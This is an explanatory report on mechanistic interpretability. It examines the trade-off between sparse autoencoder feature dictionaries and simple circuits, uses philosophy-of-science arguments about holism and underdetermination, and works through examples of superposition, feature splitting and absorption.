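# The trade-off between sparse feature dictionaries and simple circuits in neural networks

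## What are feature dictionaries and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. To build an explanation, researchers choose a set of features, which are the things they think the network represents at each stage, and a circuit, which is a diagram of how those features produce one another. Each choice constrains the other, since features that give a short description of every stage can make the connections between stages complicated. Because of this dependence, when an explanation fails, it is not obvious that any test can show whether the circuit or the features are at fault.

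### Activations, neurons and superposition

Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each one. The list at a given place in the network is called an activation. An activation with 1,000 numbers is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

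The main list for each token is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token alone, and every layer then adds something to it. Attention, one part of a layer, brings in information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream $h$ by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number in that list, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length:

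$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Layers only add to the stream, so its content at any depth is the starting encoding plus everything that earlier attention and MLP parts have written. This description follows *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), and leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation. The additive structure lets researchers ask what each part contributed.

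Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes them inconvenient to use as features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they seem to be the normal case in language models. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation covering more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of the other neurons may have good short explanations that GPT-4 failed to find. There is even less reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could transform the stream with an invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the weights that read from it, and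 have a network with identical behaviour but quite different entries.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a very small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, in directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two features, in directions that overlapped.

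A small example shows why it matters that features are rarely active. A network can store five features in two dimensions by giving them directions of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. It reads each feature by projecting the stored point onto that feature's direction. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 although they are absent, and the other two read −0.81. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes the interference and leaves the true feature at 0.69. But when two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and stays positive after the subtraction, while the two active ones read only 0.19 and are set to zero. If each feature is active independently on one input in a hundred, at least two of the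 five are active together on only about one input in a thousand, so the network gains three extra features in exchange for an occasional mistake.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are evidence for it, but they have other possible causes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that feature directions could be at an angle to the neuron axes, in which case each neuron would respond to several features even if there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition, so the success of those methods does not prove that superposition is present.

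### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose each activation really is the sum of a few directions from a large stock. Then a procedure that looks for a stock with this property might recover the features. The result is a feature dictionary, and the standard tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply to language models. An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give, an encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into a longer list $z$ with $n$ entries, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

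$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The $n$ units of $z$ are the latents. Each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in activation space, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

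$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, but that number does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. They therefore penalize the sum of strengths instead.

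An SAE could reduce the penalty without turning off any latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also pushes the strengths of latents that should be active towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty by training on reconstruction error alone. They use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a later variant that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, so that an activation with little information uses few latents.

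Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Reconstruction error is usually reported as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than the guess. A more demanding check replaces the original activation with the copy and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. Gao and colleagues did this with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, and the altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on an older scale, where 0 per cent corresponds to deleting the activation and 100 per cent to leaving it intact. The compute comparison is more informative, because deletion damages predictions so much that nearly any copy looks good beside it.

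A latent is a unit that training produced, and it may or may not match a feature, meaning something the network uses. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also justify the separate word by noting that researchers already use "feature" for several different ideas. Researchers usually argue for a match one latent at a time. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds almost only to apostrophes. When they removed its direction from the activation, the prediction of the letter "s" fell the most, as one would expect if the network uses that direction to complete words like "let's".

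### Circuits, edges and the Jacobian

A circuit is a graph that describes a computation. Its nodes can be whole components of the network, such as attention heads, or features. In this report, they are features or the latents that represent them. An edge runs from one node to another if the first helps compute the second.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model at Anthropic, using latents from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's computation. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answered "basketball". In the circuit, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through latents that promote the names of sports in general. Another runs from Jordan's name through latents for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the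 starting point of either path changed the answer substantially but affected the other starting point comparatively little, as the circuit predicts, since the two paths run in parallel.

That circuit holds for one prompt. The strength of each edge is the activity of the source latent multiplied by a weight, so an inactive latent has no outgoing edges on that prompt, even if its weights are large. Other circuits cover a task, which researchers define by a collection of prompts. The most general kind of edge holds for all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such edges in the part of the weight between latents that comes from the direct path through the residual stream, which is the same for every prompt. They ran into interference again, because millions of latents read from and write to the same stream. Two latents that are never active together can therefore have a large weight between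 them that never affects anything. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to unrelated or unintelligible latents. Scaling each weight by how often the pair is active together revealed more sensible connections, but it also made the edges depend on the text used to measure them.

The Jacobian is a way to detect edges by calculus. It is a table with one row for each output and one column for each input, and each entry is a derivative, the rate at which that output changes as that input changes slightly. Take two inputs and two outputs:

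$$y_1 = 2x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 3)$$

When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the ReLU is off. When $x_2 = 5$, it is on. The Jacobians at these two points are

$$J(1,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1,5) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry is zero at every point because $x_2$ never affects $y_1$, so the edge from $x_2$ to $y_1$ is missing for all inputs. The bottom right entry is zero at the first point and 1 at the second, so the edge from $x_2$ to $y_2$ exists only on some inputs. The zero at the first point is a little misleading because, although a small change in $x_2$ does nothing there, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 5 adds 2 to $y_2$.

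The Jacobian of a language model layer is the table of derivatives of each latent after the layer with respect to each latent before it. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) treat near-zero entries in this table as missing edges in the graph connecting the latents, and train dictionaries that produce many such entries. They acknowledge that a graph with few edges always has a Jacobian with few non-zero entries, but that the converse can fail because derivatives only describe how the layer behaves near a given input.

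### What "simple" can mean

Farnik and colleagues explain the need for few edges by comparison with computer programs. A programmer can work out what a function of 5 arguments does, but a function of 32,000 arguments is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. The larger number is realistic, since an activation with 1,000 entries and a dictionary 32 times as wide give 32,000 latents on each side of a layer. If only 32 are active on a given token, then at most 32 can feed any one output latent on that token. But a different 32 will be active on the next token, and over enough text the same output may depend on thousands of inputs. Dropping the weak edges is also unsafe. A LessWrong post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, observes that a latent in a standard SAE is typically slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier latents, whose small contributions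 can sum to a large effect.

A feature description can be simple because few latents are active on each token (a low L0) or because the dictionary has few latents in total. These two goals conflict. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could give every possible activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would have the lowest possible L0 and no reconstruction error, but nobody would learn anything from it.

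Simplicity in a circuit can mean few edges or short paths. Ameisen and colleagues measure the average length of the paths from the input tokens to the output, reasoning that a shorter path has fewer links to interpret. Here too, improving one measure can worsen another. Suppose an output is the sum of 32,000 inputs. Connecting each input directly gives paths of one step and a node with 32,000 incoming edges. Adding the inputs in groups of five, then the subtotals in groups of five, and so on, leaves no node with more than five incoming edges, but the paths grow to seven steps and the total number of edges rises to about 40,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the subtotals are meaningful features.

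The SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstructions and few active latents, but it has no term for edges or paths. Sharkey and colleagues object more generally that dictionaries decompose the activations entering and leaving a network's mechanisms without describing the mechanisms themselves. Researchers have to work out the circuit after training, using whatever latents the SAE learned.

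## Can a set of features be tested apart from a circuit?

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE, builds a circuit from its latents, and predicts from the circuit that suppressing latent A will weaken latent B in a later layer. The researcher suppresses A, but B does not change. Perhaps there is no edge from A to B. The edge may also be real, but A may be only a fragment of the relevant feature, with other latents still carrying the rest. A second path may have compensated for the loss, or the suppression may have produced an activation that never occurs on real text. The prediction assumed that none of these problems was present, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is.

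Philosophers call the view that evidence tests hypotheses only in groups holism, and they have argued about it for more than a century.

### Duhem and Quine on testing hypotheses in groups

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of holism in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. One of his examples concerns polarised light, whose waves vibrate in a single direction. F. E. Neumann held that this direction is parallel to a plane called the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating light and dark bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

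Duhem pointed out that Wiener had needed much more than Neumann's hypothesis to predict the bands. For instance, Wiener assumed that the intensity of light at a point depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration there, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates this intensity. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already shown how to keep Neumann's hypothesis by tying intensity to the average potential energy instead. According to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990), Poincaré's analysis prompted Duhem's general claim that a physicist can only test a group of hypotheses together. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but not which.

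Some hypotheses cannot be tested alone. Duhem's example is the chemical law of multiple proportions, which implies that when the same elements form different compounds, their proportions are related by whole numbers. No measurement could contradict this, because large enough whole numbers can match any measured ratio as closely as one likes. The law could be rejected only along with the chemical theory that uses it. Similarly, a wide enough dictionary can fit any activations, so the idea that every activation is a sum of a few features becomes testable only together with a claim about how many features there are or what the network does with them.

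Duhem intended the argument only for physics. He thought a physiologist who cuts a nerve root could observe whether a limb stops moving without relying on the theory under test. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further and held that experience can test science only as a whole. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none there, could give up the belief, or could keep it by claiming to have hallucinated or even by amending the laws of logic. Quine thought people usually avoid such drastic revisions because they prefer simple theories and small changes.

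Duhem's narrower claim is enough to create a problem for interpretability. After the prediction about A and B fails, the researcher must decide which of four or five assumptions to reject, even if arithmetic is not in question.

### Poincaré's heated sphere

Poincaré's best-known argument about what experiments can establish concerns geometry. In Euclidean geometry, the kind taught at school, the circumference of a circle is $2\pi$ times its radius. Other consistent geometries give other ratios. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré describes an imaginary world in which measuring large circles would not establish which geometry is true of space.

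The world is the inside of a sphere of radius $R$. It is hottest at the centre and cools to absolute zero at the edge, and the temperature at a distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $R^2 - r^2$. Every body there, whatever its material, expands and contracts with temperature in the same way, and does so instantly. A ruler therefore shrinks as someone carries it outwards:

$$\text{length of the ruler at distance } r \;\propto\; R^2 - r^2$$

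The inhabitants and their steps shrink too. If a step at the centre covers one hundredth of the radius, walking halfway to the edge takes 55 steps instead of 50. Getting 99 per cent of the way takes 265 steps, and 99.9 per cent takes 380. The inhabitants never reach the edge, and they take their world to be infinite. If they pace out the circle that lies halfway to the edge, they count 55 steps for its radius and 419 for its circumference, a ratio of 7.6.

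They cannot see the shrinking, because Poincaré also supposes that the material filling the sphere bends light. Its refractive index is inversely proportional to $R^2 - r^2$, so light travelling between two points follows the path that takes the fewest steps.

The inhabitants can describe this world in two ways. In one, space is Euclidean, bodies change size with temperature, and light travels along curves. In the other, bodies keep their size and light travels straight, but space has the geometry of Nikolai Lobachevsky, in which a circle's circumference is more than $2\pi$ times its radius. Both descriptions predict the same step counts. Poincaré expected people who grew up in the sphere to prefer Lobachevsky's geometry and visitors from Earth to keep Euclid's. He thought experience could show each group which geometry was more convenient, but not which was true.

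The example depends on heat affecting all bodies alike. Poincaré also imagined a sphere containing some bodies that expand with heat and others that hardly do. Only one kind of ruler would then give Euclidean results. Poincaré took this as proof that experiments are about bodies and never about space. The inhabitants might more naturally conclude that heat was distorting one set of rulers.

Einstein (1921), in *Geometry and Experience*, put Poincaré's position into a formula. If $G$ is the geometry and $P$ is all the laws of physics, then experience can test only

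$$(G) + (P)$$

so one may choose $G$ freely and adjust $P$ to fit. Einstein thought that Poincaré was right in principle. But physics did not yet have a theory of matter from which to derive the behaviour of measuring rods, and until it did, Einstein proposed to treat rods as direct indicators of distance. Measurement can then decide the geometry. This was more than a stipulation, because it assumes that two rods that match once will match always and everywhere. Einstein cited evidence for the corresponding assumption about clocks: atoms of the same element have the same frequencies, which is why they produce sharp spectral lines.

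Poincaré predicted that if astronomers ever found that starlight did not fit Euclidean geometry, everyone would revise optics and keep the geometry. Einstein gave up Euclidean geometry in general relativity, and said that the theory would have been impossible if he had not treated geometry as a matter for measurement. This does not quite refute Poincaré. An editors' note to *Geometry and Experience* in Einstein's papers cites the philosopher Michael Friedman's observation that Einstein, unlike Poincaré, did not face a choice between equivalent geometries.

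### Features as geometry, circuits as physics

The argument applies to neural networks only by analogy, since none of these authors wrote about them, and the analogy may fail. The basis corresponds to geometry, the circuit to physics, and measured activations and the results of interventions to the experience that both must fit. On this view, researchers can test the basis and the circuit only together, because a list of features does not predict what the network will do next, and a circuit has no content until someone says what its nodes are. Researchers can also often simplify one by complicating the other. For example, an output that adds two numbers needs two incoming edges if the numbers are the features, but only one if their sum is a feature.

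Researchers usually train an SAE and then look for a circuit among its latents. This resembles Poincaré's advice to choose the simplest geometry and accept the complications this adds to the physics. Einstein instead accepted a more complex geometry for the sake of the theory as a whole.

The analogy fails when a dictionary loses information. Suppose two activations produce the same latents at the same strengths, but the network behaves differently when one is swapped for the other. Then no circuit built only from those latents can be right, because it would produce the same output for both activations. A researcher can show this without any hypothesis about the circuit. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions is one such test, and the GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues did poorly on it. A defender of the dictionary could add a node to the circuit for everything the latents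 miss, but nobody would be able to interpret that node.

Geometry has no equivalent of the replacement test. Poincaré compared changing geometries to measuring in toises, an old French unit, instead of metres, since either unit can express any length. Dictionaries are interchangeable like this only if they lose nothing. The replacement test can therefore rule out some dictionaries, but it can't show which is best, since the raw neurons pass it perfectly.

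Some claims about circuits can likewise be tested without reference to features. If a researcher swaps the whole activation at one token for the activation from another prompt, and the model's answer stays the same, then the answer did not depend on any difference between the two activations, whatever basis is used to describe them. This test does not show which features within an activation matter or what they do. The argument for holism applies to these finer questions.

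### Finding the faulty assumption

Duhem thought that physicists could use "good sense" to decide how to respond when a prediction failed. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years with one correction after another, could logically have added another. He gave up instead, and Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

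Good sense is easier to recognise afterwards. When the orbits of Uranus and Mercury departed from the predictions of Newton's mechanics, astronomers kept the mechanics and guessed in each case that there was an unseen planet. They were right about Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. But Vulcan, the planet they proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, does not exist, and the orbit was only explained later by general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses these cases to argue that good sense offers little relief from Duhem's problem. Likewise, a researcher who explains a failed intervention by a missing latent may be proposing one that does not exist.

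Strict holism, as Sober (2004) formulates it, is hard to believe. On this view, the failure of a joint prediction cannot count more heavily against one of the hypotheses than another. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure of the latents and 50 per cent sure of an edge between two of them, and regards these as independent questions. If both are right, an intervention must have a certain effect; if either is wrong, it will have none. If the effect does not appear, then by the rules of probability, confidence in the edge should fall from 50 to 9 per cent, but confidence in the latents only from 90 to 82, so the failure counts mostly against the edge. Duhem could accept this calculation, since he said that such a verdict is only as good as the physicist's confidence in everything else. The verdict here depends mostly on the initial 90 per cent confidence in the latents, and the researcher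 needs grounds for that figure.

Adolf Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, argued against the idea that one can always save a hypothesis by changing the assumptions around it. Logic does not guarantee that suitable assumptions exist, so anyone who wants to save a hypothesis must produce them. They must also be nontrivial, which rules out simply adding the unexpected result as a new assumption. Grünbaum offered the testing of geometry as a case where a hypothesis cannot be saved this way. *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian Theses* (1990) argues that this counterexample fails, but the requirement to produce the assumptions does not depend on it.

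In neural networks, a researcher can trivially rescue any basis that keeps all the information in an activation. A circuit can translate the features back into the original numbers, run the network's own layer on them, and translate the output into features again. Its predictions are always correct, but it is worthless as an explanation because the middle step is the computation the researcher wanted to understand. Including that step is not much better than assuming the result. To satisfy Grünbaum, the rescue would have to be a circuit that someone could read. A given basis may not have one, so a researcher who blames the circuit and keeps the features should have to show a better circuit.

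Clark Glymour proposed a way to test parts of a theory separately, called bootstrapping, in which a scientist uses some of the theory's hypotheses to test others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Newton's law of gravitation. The law describes forces, but the evidence, Kepler's laws, describes only the paths and timing of the planets. Newton used another part of the theory, the second law of motion, to calculate the forces on the planets from their motions, and these forces varied with distance as the law of gravitation requires. Different motions would have given different forces, so the law could have failed the test.

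Duhem had used the same episode to support holism. If Newton's law is true, the planets also pull on one another and on the sun, so Kepler's laws are slightly false and Newton cannot have derived the law from them. For Duhem, the real test came when astronomers compared the predicted deviations from Kepler's orbits with the observed ones, which required all of mechanics as well as the optics of their telescopes. A reviewer of Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* judged Glymour's reconstruction of Newton's method better than Duhem's. David Christensen found counterexamples to the formal version of bootstrapping, and in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* Glymour accepted that they made it untenable, but left open whether the basic idea could survive.

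Researchers can use the basic idea of bootstrapping without the formal theory. To test the edge from A to B, they can assume the latents are correct, add A's decoder direction to the activation and measure whether B rises, falls or stays the same. Other experiments can test the latents themselves. If circuits for many unrelated tasks fail whenever they include A and work otherwise, the fault is probably in A. These tests help find the faulty part of one explanation, but they don't help choose between two complete explanations that use different latents and pass their own tests equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these problems as holist and contrastive underdetermination, and bootstrapping addresses only the first.

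### Taking the watch apart

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel to find the broken one. Someone studying a neural network is much closer to the watchmaker, because they know every weight, can read every activation exactly, and can set any of them to any value and run the network again. Wiener had to trust theories of light intensity and photographic plates, but reading a number from a computer's memory requires nothing comparable.

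This rules out many possible causes when a prediction fails. It also gives interpretability researchers a different goal from physicists, who are looking for unknown laws. Interpretability researchers already have the exact formula for the network and want a description that a person can follow.

Two sources of doubt remain. First, a researcher can set a neuron to zero without any theory of what it represents, but suppressing a latent relies on the SAE for both the direction to remove and the amount. Second, setting activations to arbitrary values can put the network in states that no text would produce, and its behaviour in those states may be a poor guide to its normal operation.

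Even complete access to a network cannot distinguish two descriptions that agree about every activation and every intervention. This may not be a problem. John Norton (2003) argues that presenting pairs of theories with the same observable consequences is a self-defeating way to support underdetermination. One reason to agree is that when a simple rule translates one theory into the other, they may be the same theory in two notations. If two explanations of a network differ only by such a rule, there may be no fact about which is correct.

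In practice, researchers rarely keep the exact descriptions. They delete weak edges and tolerate small errors, so two circuits that were equivalent before pruning can make different predictions afterwards. Interventions can then provide evidence for one circuit over the other, but experiments are needed to show whether that evidence is strong enough to single one out.

Following Einstein's treatment of rods, researchers could also agree that some measurable property, such as having few connections to other features, identifies the genuine features, and then measure which directions have it. The choice of property would be partly a convention. But rods work as a standard because they match wherever anyone compares them, and a standard for features would need similar support, such as different methods finding the same features.

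### Simplicity and vocabulary

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties with preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Simplicity has proved hard to define, and there seems to be no reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Someone who mainly wants a readable explanation might accept the second difficulty, but would still need to know what to count when measuring simplicity.

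Whether a wide feature dictionary is a good trade depends on how much it simplifies the circuit, so counting its features is not enough. Quine describes a similar trade with the example of a mathematician who knows only the rational numbers, meaning fractions and whole numbers. Many of these numbers have no rational square root, and the rules of algebra are full of exceptions. Adding the irrational numbers gives the mathematician far more entities but much simpler rules.

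Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955, shows that the simplicity of a statement also depends on the words available. A thing is grue if someone examines it before the year 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the same evidence, but the first implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2050 are green, and the second implies that they are blue. Which word seems more complicated also depends on the vocabulary we start with. We need a date to define "grue" using "green" and "blue". But if we define "bleen" by swapping green and blue in the definition of grue, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise.

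David Lewis made the problem worse in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) by showing that any theory, however complicated, can be stated in the simplest possible form. We can invent a predicate F that is true of everything if the theory holds and of nothing if it does not, then state the theory as "everything is F". Lewis concluded that comparisons of simplicity make sense only within a restricted vocabulary, whose basic words stand for natural properties.

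The same trick works on circuits. We can define each feature before a layer as the value that one feature after the layer will take. Each later feature then depends on exactly one earlier feature, so the circuit could hardly have fewer edges. But the complexity has moved into the definitions, because computing an earlier feature now requires running the layer. SAEs exclude such features by restricting the encoder to one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function. This restriction serves the same purpose as Lewis's natural properties, and it needs its own defence, because a network might store information in a form that no such encoder can read.

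## Why does the sparsest dictionary not give the simplest circuit?

Training fixes an SAE's latents before anyone looks for a circuit among them. In January 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that this is likely to give researchers "features of the activations" when they want "features of the model".

Features of the activations describe statistical patterns in the activations at one layer. One could look for them by searching for the features that describe those activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the ones its own computations are built around. Chughtai and Bushnaq's working definition is that these are the features that give the whole network's circuit the fewest edges and the clearest division into modules.

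The two sets of features could coincide. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe four imaginary cases in which they do not.

### Patterns that the network does not use

Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In all the available data, the points $(x, y)$ lie on one complicated curve, but the network does not use this relationship between them. The activations still reflect the curve because they are transformations of the inputs, so a dictionary trained on them will use some latents to describe it. Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size could learn to use. Fully explaining the activations could therefore be harder than fully explaining the network.

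Something similar happens in real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a place in one network where the direction along which activations varied most had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while a dictionary trained on the network's output used two.

Directions with little variance can also strongly affect a model's output. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers used averaged derivatives to find the part of a concept's activation that most affects which words a model produces. This part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part of a second concept's activation put the second concept among the model's top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest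 of the activation was replaced instead. Losing such a small part adds little to an SAE's squared reconstruction error, so training on that error does little to preserve it, though the experiment did not test how much of it SAEs lose.

An SAE can also miss a direction that the network does use, if nothing in the activations marks it out. Suppose a layer has ten neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and so on up to $\text{ReLU}(x-9)$, and its output is

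$$\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + \dots + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-9)$$

This sum equals $x^2$ at every whole number from 0 to 10. For example, $x = 3$ gives $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The rest of the network uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neurons, the one with weights 1, 2, 2, …, 2. The nine directions at right angles to it don't affect the rest of the network. But if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the activations vary most along a direction that gives more weight to neurons with low thresholds and almost none to the tenth, even though the tenth neuron's weight in the output is as large as any other's.

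In this small layer, the right direction is obvious from the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq's more realistic version has 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so the functions share neurons. Latents trained on such a layer might look meaningful, since each would tend to respond when a particular function was in use, but their connections to the next layer could still be complicated.

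In another case, the network uses a curve but divides it differently from the SAE. An SAE might cover a curve in ten-dimensional space with 500 latents, each for one short segment. The network might instead use 100 directions that describe most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches more finely. Most of the 500 latents would then match none of the 100 directions. Which stretches are best described finely depends on what later layers do, and the SAE's training data contain no information about that. Such curves do occur in language models. Shi and colleagues mention one that represents a count of characters.

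### Colour and shape

In the remaining case, suppose the network processes one object at a time, and each object has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. The network's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. All 20 directions have length one and are at right angles to each other.

One dictionary for 10 colours and 10 shapes has a latent for each colour and each shape, giving 20 latents with two active at a time. Another has a latent for each combination, such as "red square", giving 100 latents with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. The combined latents have the lower L0, and they also have a lower penalty under the standard SAE objective, because one latent at strength 1.41 replaces two at strength 1.

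Suppose later layers contain ten features that each respond to one colour and ten that each respond to one shape. With separate latents, each of these features needs one incoming edge, for a total of 20. With combined latents, the later feature for red needs an edge from "red square", "red circle" and each of the eight other red latents. Each of the other features also needs ten edges, for a total of 200.

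A different network might produce the same activations but store a separate fact about each of the 100 combinations. Combined latents would then need only one edge per fact, while separate latents would need two, one for the colour and one for the shape.

| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Edges if later layers read colour and shape separately | Edges if later layers read each combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
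| Combined | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Separate | 20 | 2 | 20 | 200 |

An SAE sees the same activations in both networks, so it has no way to learn a different dictionary for each.

Chughtai and Bushnaq do not claim that SAEs always learn combinations. Suppose $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present at once, and a combined latent is active whenever both its colour and its shape are present. A dictionary of combined latents then has an L0 of $k^2$, while a dictionary of separate colour and shape latents has an L0 of $2k$. These are equal at $k = 2$, but the separate dictionary is sparser for $k \geq 3$. At $k = 3$, for example, its L0 is 6, compared with 9 for the combined dictionary.

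This comparison applies to L0, which TopK SAEs control directly. A penalty on the sum of strengths can favour combinations even when more latents are active. At $k = 3$, nine combined latents can reconstruct the activation at a strength of 0.47 each, for a total of 4.2, while the six separate latents total 6. Limited dictionary width favours separate latents, since an SAE with many other things to describe may not have 100 latents to spare for combinations. In either case, the network may be using the less sparse description.

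### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers had seen signs of combined latents before 2025. When they train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several specific latents often replace a general one. They call this feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Anthropic's researchers found one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In a dictionary of 16,384, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's true features were even finer, and that the latents in narrow dictionaries were summaries of them.

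*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) suggests instead that the network may have one feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text. A wide SAE may combine these features because one latent can then activate in place of two. Till also pointed out that common combinations could take up latents that rare features need, leaving some of those features out of the dictionary.

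The SAE objective can favour splitting features that have no real subdivisions. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the objective than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. But *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that some of the extra latents in a larger SAE carry new information and mostly reduce the reconstruction error, while others are finer versions of latents in the smaller SAE and mostly reduce the sparsity penalty.

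Splitting makes circuits larger. Shi and colleagues report that in GPT-2, at least ten latents together represented a binary property concerning the order of names in a sentence. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. A circuit that uses this property needs at least ten edges, when one might be enough.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a related problem that is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" carried the missing information. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it activated about five times as strongly as the first latent, which made up the difference. Removing the "short" latent greatly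 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first took out the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S".

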